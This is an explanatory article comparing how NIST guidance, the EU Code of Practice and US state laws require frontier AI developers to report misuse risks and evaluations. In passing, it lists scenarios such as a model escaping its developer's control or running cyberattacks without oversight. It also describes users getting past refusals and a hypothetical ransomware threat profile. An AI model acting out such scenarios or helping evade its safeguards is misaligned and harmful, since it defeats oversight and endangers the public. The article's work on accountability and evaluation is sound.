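# Contents and updating of transparency reports for frontier AI models

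## What counts as a transparency report, and which rules ask for one

In AI governance, a transparency report is a public document in which the developer of an advanced model describes the model's risks, how it assessed them and how it manages them. Developers usually publish one when they release a model, and they mostly title it "system card" or "model card". For years they did this by choice or under voluntary pledges. California has required it by law since January 2026, New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027, and the European Union has a more detailed version that goes to a regulator. (Internet companies use the same phrase for their counts of government requests for user data, which is an unrelated practice.)

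For misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help, the report has to explain what the model could help a malicious person do and why its developer still thinks release is acceptable. Test results address only the first point, so readers also need the developer's reasoning. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks developers to write down their basis for judging the risk adequately managed, including that it lay within the organisation's own risk tolerance.

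### Misuse risk, threat profiles and marginal risk

The NIST draft's glossary also defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm, where "risk" combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. Accidents, such as a model giving a nurse the wrong dose, can be serious but fall outside this definition.

A threat profile makes the risk concrete enough to test. It has four parts: the malicious task, the person or group who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that use would cause harm. For example, a petty criminal with little programming skill might want to extort money from a small hospital. The task is to write ransomware and get it onto the hospital's network. The criminal asks the model for code piece by piece and pastes the error messages back in until the program runs. The harm comes when staff lose access to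 patient records and have to delay treatment.

Marginal risk is the additional or novel misuse risk that this model introduces. Criminals can already buy ransomware kits, so the hospital was in some danger before the model existed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 such people try each year, that 20 succeed with the tools already on sale and 50 would succeed with the model, and that each attack costs its victims $1 million. The expected damage with the model is $50 million a year, and $30 million of that is due to the model. The calculation is harder if easy help also tempts people who would never have tried, and NIST lists a larger pool of malicious actors among the ways a model can add to harm.

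NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the draft, presents the emphasis on marginal risk as one of the main changes from the previous version. The emphasis is sensible, since a developer should not be held responsible for information that any search engine can find. But a marginal figure means little unless the reader knows the baseline. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, a developer who includes that model in the baseline can report almost no marginal risk. Later developers can do the same while the total risk keeps growing.

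### The documents and how they differ

Model cards came first, proposed in 2019 by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short standard document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, test results and limits. Their main concern was uneven performance, and deliberate misuse was secondary. A classifier that works well on average may work badly for some groups of people, and a buyer should be able to see that.

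By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, concern had shifted toward misuse. The model's system card described what outside experts were able to get early versions to produce on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, and showed some of those answers alongside the public version's. The word "system" fits because much of the protection came from usage policies and monitoring, which a document about the model alone would have left out.

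Four other documents are related to these two. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models together and isn't tied to a particular release. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. An incident report is a notice to an authority about something that has already gone wrong.

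| Document | Author | Main reader | Subject | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | People who build with the model or study it | One model | Release |
| System card | Developer | The public | One model with the product and safeguards around it | Release |
| Safety framework | Developer | The public and regulators | The whole company's policy | Standing, with periodic review |
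| Risk report | Developer | The public | All the developer's models together | Fixed intervals |
| Model Report | Signatory of the EU Code | EU AI Office | One model with systemic risk | Before release in the EU, then updates |
| Incident report | Developer, and in some states members of the public | A public authority | One event | Hours or days after discovery |

Developers use the names for these documents loosely, and a long release document full of misuse tests may be titled "model card". Compliance with US law depends on a document's content. Under New York's amended statute, a developer counts as compliant if the required information appears in a larger document, "including a system card or model card" (New York State Senate, 2026). *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill shortly before it became law, describes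 the same rule.

A system card or a risk report counts as a transparency report, and a model card counts if it deals with harm and does more than list languages and benchmark scores. The Model Report covers the right subjects, but it goes to a regulator and is confidential. Incident reports are also confidential. Both states exempt them from public records law, and the public gets only a yearly summary without names. A safety framework is public, but it describes policy rather than findings about a particular model. It is still useful to read alongside a system card, because readers need to know where a threshold lies to understand a claim that a model stayed below it.

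California and New York also require a confidential counterpart to the risk report. The largest developers must send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. An earlier version of the California bill would have made this material public, but the legislature removed that provision.

### The voluntary instruments

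Three sets of pledges came before the laws. In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. That October, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that set a similar expectation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. None of the three carries a legal penalty. They matter now mainly because later rules drew on them, and NIST suggests that developers align their transparency reports with all three.

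NIST's own guideline, AI 800-1, is also voluntary. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and collected comments from more than 70 experts. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. The draft covers "dual-use foundation models", which it defines as broadly trained, general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. Most of its advice is for the companies that first develop such models, with shorter advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms and others later in the supply chain. Its recommended practices include publishing transparency reports regularly.

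NIST seems not to have finalized its draft guidelines on managing misuse risk. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, shows them still at the consultation stage, and the last event it lists is the close of comments in March 2025. The draft rests partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft's release. Although the draft is not binding, it is a useful yardstick because it remains the most detailed public statement from a US agency of what a misuse report should contain.

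### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to meet them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that a provider may decline the Code and show compliance by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as requests for information, access to models and recalls, start on 2 August 2026.

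The Code's "Transparency" chapter obliges signatories to keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office, or to companies that build on the model, when they ask. It encourages signatories to publish this documentation but does not require it. The Safety and Security chapter covers misuse. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under this chapter, signatories write a safety framework and a Model Report, and they submit the Model Report before release.

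The public receives less detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when needed to reduce risk, but they can skip even these for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The EU may therefore have the best-informed regulator of the jurisdictions covered here, while the public may learn less from the Code than from the system cards that companies publish anyway.

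### The three state laws

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened an expert group, whose report led to SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the law took effect on 1 January 2026, except for some duties of state bodies that begin in 2027.

The law covers "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only "large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework and include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report. A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a report with basic facts such as the model's release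 date, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Under the law, this can be a complete transparency report even if it doesn't discuss how the model might help criminals.

New York's governor signed the final, amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, so one document should satisfy both states.

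The differences are in the rules surrounding the report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that implements the act. It also describes a portal, already open, where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters.

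Both statutes concern "catastrophic risk", which is a much narrower thing than NIST's misuse risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
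- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons item is plainly about misuse, so a developer can satisfy the two statutes without mentioning most everyday misuse. The hospital ransomware above would fall far short of the damage threshold, and on a plain reading it would be excluded even if it caused a billion dollars in damage, because the criminal was steering the model throughout. The definition also excludes sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of real people, both of which NIST counts among misuse harms.

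The statutes exclude risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is in effect a marginal-risk test, but a developer cannot use it to discount an answer because a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. NIST is less strict and recommends comparison with "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities, as one way to estimate risk.

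Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report on the New York portal. Like the other two states, Illinois requires transparency reports before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows.

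Illinois requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, but its sponsors narrowed it to meet opposition. Unlike system cards, frameworks and risk reports, the audit will give the public a document written by someone other than the developer.

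### Whether federal law will override the states

The federal government has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can do this.

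Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in Congress on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws cover these same subjects, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would apply to laws already enacted.

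That clause may be dropped. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws less protective than it. The full text had not been released by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him in the House, where Democrats take the majority in January. If the floor version became law, a developer would probably still write its report to meet the strictest state's standard.

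As of early December 2026, the state laws stand. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes states continuing to regulate AI in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. More states may follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel that he would reintroduce a bill he had withdrawn earlier in the year, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

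## What the guidance and laws require a report to say about misuse

Three texts detail what a developer should report: Practice 7.1 of NIST's 2025 draft, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, and the part of California's SB 53 on transparency reports. NIST's list is the fullest for public reports, but it is voluntary. The EU's list is far more detailed, but it covers the Model Report, which developers send to the AI Office. California's list is short, and it is the only one of the three that legally requires publication.

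### What NIST asks developers to publish

In Practice 7.1, NIST recommends that developers regularly publish reports covering key details of misuse risks, how the developers assess and manage those risks, and a roadmap for improving safety and security.

The first item on the list is the methods and results that developers share from their evaluations of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, both before and after deployment. Only this item lets readers judge how much help the model could give a malicious user. Readers need the methods as well as the results because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Tests after deployment show whether the original findings still hold. NIST warns that malicious actors keep learning how to augment a model and get around its safeguards after its release, so a launch-day result can become too optimistic even if the model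 doesn't change.

Developers also describe their safeguards and how they apply in each distribution channel. A company might run a misuse filter on its own app, rely on a cloud provider to run another, and have no filter on copies that people download, even though the model could have the same capabilities in all three places. Readers need this breakdown to know which malicious users would encounter a safeguard.

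Information about training data helps explain why a model did badly on a dangerous task. NIST asks developers for the criteria they used to select and filter their data and, when possible, for the sources. Suppose a model fails to help with a biological task. If its developer removed biological sequence data before training, the model may lack the knowledge, and someone who strips out its safeguards might gain little. If the developer kept the data and trained the model to refuse, anyone who gets past the refusals can probably still get the knowledge. Test results often can't distinguish these two cases, particularly when the testers used only the public version.

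Many people use a model inside another company's product, so NIST also asks developers to share the steps those companies should take to manage misuse. These steps show other readers how much of that work the developer has left to its customers. If the developer released the model on the assumption that every customer will screen its own users, readers can ask whether customers are likely to do it.

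The item on internal processes covers how the organisation assesses risks and makes development and deployment decisions. Two companies could publish identical test results even though only one lets its safety team stop a release. Facts about the model would not show this difference, which matters most when results are borderline and the public has to rely on the developer's judgement.

The last item, alignment with the White House, G7 and Seoul commitments, makes it easier to check a company's conduct against its promises, though it adds no new facts about the model. It is also the weakest item, because a developer that considers aligning with the commitments and decides not to has still followed the advice.

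The list in Practice 7.1 doesn't include the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. NIST recommends that developers record those reasons when they decide on a deployment, but under a different practice. It recommends sharing such records "as appropriate" with other developers and companies in the supply chain, and doesn't mention the public. A report could therefore cover every item on the list without explaining how the evidence led to the decision to release.

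### What changed between the two NIST drafts

NIST's 2024 draft already contained most of this list, but it covered only evaluations from before deployment and didn't mention roadmaps. The later changes on both points are clear improvements. Readers can use a roadmap to hold the developer to its plans. If a company says it will strengthen its monitoring by the summer, it should say in its next report whether it did.

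Other changes gave developers more discretion. NIST added "when possible" to the item on training data and loosened the item on governance. The 2024 draft asked for details of the organisation's internal structure and of its process for mapping, measuring and managing misuse risk. The 2025 draft asks for "relevant details" of internal processes and no longer mentions internal structure. However, the new wording covers decisions about development as well as deployment, which could include a decision to train a more capable model before the company can protect it from theft.

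NIST made a more serious change in Practice 7.2, which covers sharing information about risk management beyond the public report. In 2024 the stated purpose of this sharing was to promote accountability. NIST wanted the recipients to be effectively independent of the people developing and deploying the model, and to have the power to hold the developer to account, for example by publicly disclosing deficiencies. This would have addressed a basic weakness of self-written reports, which is that the developer can leave out an awkward result. An outsider who had seen the developer's records could notice the omission, and under the 2024 text would have been free to disclose it.

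The 2025 draft drops this. The stated purpose is now to advance the science of AI safety, and the recipients are other developers, companies that deploy the model and others in the supply chain. Such sharing is useful because, as NIST points out, a common set of threat profiles would save everyone work. NIST would like developers to share those profiles with the public too. But sharing information with business customers or rivals is a poor substitute for giving it to an independent reviewer who has permission to publish.

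Some of the lost material reappears in the 2025 draft as part of a summary "for internal use". Under a practice on reporting channels, NIST asks developers to summarise possible limits of their evaluations and safeguards, possible deficiencies in their risk management and any errors they detect in their own disclosures. On a literal reading, a developer that finds a mistake in its published report could log it internally, leave the report uncorrected until the next regular update and still follow the guidance.

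### What commenters wanted added

The most detailed proposals on disclosure came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues, mostly researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, who commented on the 2024 draft in a personal capacity. They mainly proposed that developers of the most capable models, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, should prepare a safety case before deployment and publish a version of it. A safety case, already used in nuclear power and aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

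In its simplest form, the argument would have two steps. The developer argues that a model whose capabilities stay below certain thresholds would not pose unacceptable risk, and then that its own model stays below them. Either step could be wrong, because the thresholds may be too high or the tests may have missed a capability. Setting out the argument helps a critic say which step is wrong, which is harder when a report only lists tests and safeguards.

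The commenters also wanted developers to explain when the safety case would no longer hold. A company building on the model would then know, for instance, that connecting it to new tools could invalidate the original judgement. Since a complete safety case would contain trade secrets and detailed threat profiles, the commenters proposed several versions, with fuller ones for regulators, outside evaluators and downstream developers.

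The same commenters think estimates of the level of risk are still too unreliable to settle deployment decisions. They prefer to base those decisions on capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. A published safety case that relies on risk estimates could therefore look more rigorous than it is. That problem seems manageable, because publishing the safety case also lets readers challenge its weak arguments.

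Their other requests were more modest:

- Reports should describe how people use the model and how the developer expects them to use it, including trends.
- Developers should publish a policy on what they will share, with whom, and what they will withhold.
- Some information should go directly to the government before release, including the estimated misuse risk and what officials could do to reduce it.
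- Incident reports should include near misses, and should separate safety incidents from security incidents.

The direct reports are for cases where publication would itself be harmful. If an upcoming model will make criminals much better at hacking, the government may want to put more resources into cybersecurity before its release. NIST's 2025 list of report contents omits the safety case and the account of current and expected uses, but it includes alignment with public commitments, which these commenters had urged as an aim for the whole guideline.

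The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US civil liberties nonprofit, commented on the later draft and focused more on whether the documents would be useful. It warned that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail to be. It asked NIST to give a specific rationale for each document, because a record for internal use needs a different format from a report for outsiders. It also wanted developers to consult the intended readers when writing documents and give them a way to respond with criticism. This is good advice for transparency reports in particular, because their readers range from biosecurity specialists to small software firms, and a single long document may not serve any of them well.

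The Center also asked NIST to encourage the use of independent experts throughout, from drawing up threat profiles to testing the model before release, arguing that employees have a strong interest in how a risk assessment turns out. Independent experts would improve the evidence behind a report, but they wouldn't fully replace the recipients in the 2024 draft, because an expert can take part in an assessment without having the right to publish what went wrong.

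The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank in Oakland, proposed that developers start tracking the misuse they detect, the misuse that initially escapes detection and the reasons why safeguards fail, and share the lessons with other companies in the supply chain. The proposal doesn't mention publication, but the cases that initially escape detection would be valuable in a public report too. Readers can learn little about how well a filter works from the number of blocked accounts unless they also have some idea of how many offenders got through.

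### What the EU regulator receives

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires the Model Report to include the argument for release. A signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. This is close to the safety case that the GovAI researchers wanted, though they also wanted a public version.

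The AI Office can use much of the rest of the Model Report to check the argument. The description of the model covers how the developer trained it, how people use it, which versions are on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. It also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts) and the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse requests.

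Signatories then report their estimates of each systemic risk, comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards and acceptable with them, the whole case for release depends on those safeguards working, so the evidence that they work deserves the closest scrutiny. Signatories must also describe the limitations of their safeguards.

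The Code requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and to explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. Where applicable, signatories compare the scores with human baselines. Without that comparison, a score is hard to interpret. For example, a model's score of 60 percent on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions would be alarming if experienced scientists scored 40 percent, but much less so if they scored 95 percent.

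Each relevant evaluation also comes with at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Random choice prevents the developer from showing only flattering examples. Five samples will usually expose a fault that affects many test runs, but will often miss an occasional one. For example, if a software fault spoiled one in ten runs and made the model look weaker than it is, the chance that five random samples would include at least one spoiled run is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If the fault spoiled half the runs, the chance would be about 97 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which seems important for any test that weighs heavily in the decision to release.

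The Code gives outside evaluators a bigger role than NIST's list does. Signatories must use them unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an existing one, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The Model Report includes the evaluators' available reports and explains why the developer chose those evaluators. It also records the access and resources they had, so the AI Office can see whether a reassuring result came from a serious test.

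The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within existing confidentiality obligations. This restores a little of what NIST removed in 2025. The AI Office is also an independent recipient, much more powerful than the kind NIST had in mind, but it must treat what it receives as confidential.

In the Model Report, signatories also describe in general terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including how future versions may differ in what they can do and what new safeguards they plan. They report changes that could affect risk management beyond this one model, such as a training technique that makes it much easier to train a model across many separate sites. This information is useful to a regulator, but companies would be reluctant to publish it, and some of it could help competitors or malicious actors. A confidential report can therefore reasonably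 contain more than a public one.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail, and any public summary need only describe the assessment results and safeguards in general terms.

### What California requires

According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use. Only the intended uses and the restrictions have much to do with misuse, and both describe what the developer wants people to do with the model.

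Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, give the results and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. Since a system card can serve as the report, a company that already publishes a thorough one probably has little new writing to do. New York requires the same contents. The annual audit in Illinois is a separate document.

A duty to summarise is much weaker than the EU's duty to hand over all relevant results with samples. A developer could briefly state that it tested whether the model helps with biological weapons, found it below the company's threshold and used an outside evaluator. That would seem to touch on each of these subjects, but readers could not judge the test from it. The developer need not publish the evaluator's own report, which may be more critical than the summary.

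In the findings that open the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), created by SB 53, California legislators wrote that they intend to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The law does make it harder for a large developer to release a frontier model without publishing anything about catastrophic risk.

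### A hard case: sexual images made without consent

The guidance and laws differ in which harms they cover as well as in how much detail they require. Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that handles text and images. Its testers find that, with simple rewording of the request, the model will turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image in three out of ten attempts (an invented figure). Should the report mention this?

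NIST's draft guidance names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as current harms from misuse, so all of Practice 7.1 applies. The developer should publish its finding and method in as much detail as is safe, describe the safeguards on each distribution channel, and say whether it filtered known abusive images out of the training data. The draft gives less help with imagery than with chemical, biological and cyber misuse, since it has appendices applying the guidance to those but none on imagery. It also acknowledges that fully realistic tests can be unethical, and gives generating intimate images as an example.

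The social side of the threat may matter more here than the technical side. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a good threat profile needs to draw on how people typically make and spread such images, and that social scientists are better placed than technical researchers to find this out. A report based only on laboratory tests of the model could miss, for example, that most offenders use one kind of app.

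The answer under the EU Code is less certain. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Sexual abuse imagery isn't one of them, but it is among the examples that signatories draw on when they compile a longer list of possible risks. They then decide which of those are systemic.

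One test for a systemic risk is whether it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer could argue that the risk fails this test because much weaker models already produce such images. The opposing argument is that a widely used product can spread the harm at a scale that an obscure tool cannot, and the Code lists a model's reach among the contributing factors. Either way, the Model Report must describe how the developer identified the risks, so the AI Office could at least see the reasoning and question it.

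Under SB 53, a developer can omit its own evidence that a model often produces sexual images of real people, even if the developer bans such use. Non-consensual images harm many people one at a time, mostly in ways that fall outside the law's thresholds for casualties and property damage. The report would still have to list images among the model's outputs and state any general restriction on use, such as the ban.

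Large-scale manipulation of public opinion is one of the EU's four compulsory subjects, but it would rarely meet California's thresholds for deaths or damage, and NIST doesn't include it among its examples of misuse.

One argument for California's narrow definition is that it concentrates a new legal duty on the harms that would be hardest to undo, without stopping anyone from publishing more. A broader definition would still miss part of the problem of sexual imagery, because all of these instruments are aimed at large general-purpose models. NIST notes that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models that its guidance doesn't cover, and in 2024 it gave some image generators as an example. Schuett and colleagues suggested stating explicitly that image-only models fall outside the guideline. Still, a frontier developer that has tested its model for this kind of abuse already has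 the results, and readers have good reason to want them.

The table shows who receives each item. For the EU, "AI Office" means the full Model Report and not the public summary.

| Item | NIST 2025 draft | EU Model Report | SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses, contact details | Not listed | AI Office: expected uses and versions | Public: all frontier developers |
| Threat profiles | Supply chain and public, under Practice 7.2 | AI Office: results of risk modelling | No separate item |
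| Test methods and results | Public: before and after deployment | AI Office: all relevant results, with random samples | Public: summaries on catastrophic risk, large developers only |
| Safeguards | Public: by distribution channel | AI Office: with limitations and differences between versions | No separate item |
| Training data | Public: sources when possible | AI Office: general description | Not listed |
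| Steps for downstream developers | Public | Not listed | Not listed |
| Internal decision process | Public | AI Office | No separate item |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Developer's records; supply chain as appropriate | AI Office: with the conditions that would undo the case | No separate item |
| Outside evaluators | Not listed | AI Office: their available reports and why the developer chose them | Public: whether they took part, large developers only |
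| Future plans | Public: safety and security roadmap | AI Office: six-month outlook | Not listed |
| Sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images | Public: within scope | AI Office: how the developer considered the risk | Outside scope |

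## How to report what a model could help a malicious user do

Readers want to know how much more harm people could do with a model's help. Inferring that from a score of, say, 55 percent on a biology test takes several steps. NIST warns that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them. It also warns that inexpensive early benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. Conversely, a model sometimes looks harmless because its testers failed to elicit its full capabilities.

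McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that would let outsiders check these inferences. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that measure chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and interpretation of the results.

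### From a score to a claim about risk

Say the 55 percent comes from 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and the developer concludes that the biological risk is low. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The developer has to say which malicious users it is worried about. An undergraduate working alone and a state laboratory need different kinds of help, so a score that is reassuring about one may mean nothing for the other. STREAM calls for the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the capability of concern, with a short explanation of why the test measures that capability. Readers need these details to tell what the 55 percent is evidence of. STREAM also calls for a sample question and answer, redacted where necessary, and a note on whether the sample is typical. Otherwise, readers have to take the developer's word that the test is relevant and hard.

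The meaning of a test score depends on the question format and the grading. If each question has four options, a model that knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 55 percent on average. A score of 55 percent is a much stronger performance if the model has to write out a full procedure. An answer key that rejects correct answers in unusual units lowers the score. The report should therefore give the number of questions and their format, say who wrote and checked the answer key, and describe the grading. If people graded the answers, the report should say how often they agreed. If another model did, it should say whether anyone compared that model's grades with an expert's, since some automated graders favour answers from their own model family.

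Refusals could also lower the score without readers knowing. Suppose the testers used the version with safeguards, and it refused 60 questions and answered 110 of the other 140 correctly. Its overall score would be 55 percent, but a user who got past the refusals might get correct answers 79 percent of the time. The report therefore has to name the version tested, say whether the developer released that version, and list the safeguards that were active.

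The report should also describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts per question, any extra training, and the limits on time and output. Leaving this out is probably the most damaging omission, because readers then can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's inability or too little effort by the testers.

Sampling error is easier to report. With 200 questions, the 95 percent interval around a score of 55 percent runs from about 48 to 62. With 20 questions, it would run from about 33 to 77, too wide to support a claim that this model is safer than one that scored 65. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an interval and the number of runs. They also expect the best score to be useful alongside the average, since a single very dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

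A score also needs a baseline, such as the human baseline that the EU Code asks for where applicable. Comparing how well people do with the model and without any AI comes closer to measuring marginal risk, but it requires a study with human participants. For human baselines, STREAM asks how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the testers recruited them, and what time, resources and incentives they had. Incentives matter because poorly motivated experts score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

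A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. An earlier model is an easy one to use, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet, in which each model can seem only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing. The same problem arises when a developer counts a rival's model in the baseline for marginal risk.

The developer should also decide before testing which scores would be worrying. In one of STREAM's examples, science undergraduates score 60 percent on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60 very probably lacks the capability, while a higher score only calls for more testing. A score of 55 would therefore be reassuring, but it would show very little if the developer had chosen the threshold of 60 after seeing it. STREAM gives full credit only if the report states whether the developer set the score ranges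 before the test. Its criteria also include whether the developer registered its overall interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider.

Finally, the developer has to explain how it got from the results to "low risk". STREAM's criteria here cover:

- the weight the developer gave to each piece of evidence;
- the results that would have changed its mind;
- its forecast for the next three to six months, plus one for 12 to 24 months if people will be able to download the model;
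- the time its staff had to consider the results before release;
- any notable disagreements.

A reader would learn a lot from hearing that three of eight safety staff disagreed with the conclusion. But a developer can easily leave out such a disagreement, because outsiders can rarely find out about it.

### How STREAM scores a report

A grader gives each criterion one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if the report contains at least the stated minimum, and zero otherwise. The grader scores each test separately, but can apply the criteria on interpretation once to all tests. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 of the 28 apply to a benchmark with one kind of grader, and 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline.

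Only information in the report itself counts toward the score. For example, a report gets no credit for a human baseline published by a benchmark's inventors if the developer doesn't repeat it. A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion. They also stress that STREAM measures reporting, not safety, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. That seems right for a disclosure standard, since a reader could at least see that the test was poor. A total score is less informative, though, because all the criteria count equally. Leaving out how the graders were recruited lowers the score as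 much as leaving out the elicitation details, even though missing elicitation details can make the whole result uninterpretable.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The first version of the standard is not sufficient for studies with human participants, but an appendix with preliminary advice on reporting them recommends explaining how the researchers chose the task and borrowing from established rules for clinical trials.

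McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be relatively straightforward to extend to cyber tests. Much of it would carry over, since it already covers how testers defined success on long, multi-step tasks and what tools and environment the model had. A cyber version would probably also need to cover whether the target had active defenders and whether the model received hints about the weakness. In the meantime, developers can use NIST's appendix on cyber misuse and the EU Code's evaluation requirements, which also cover cyber offence.

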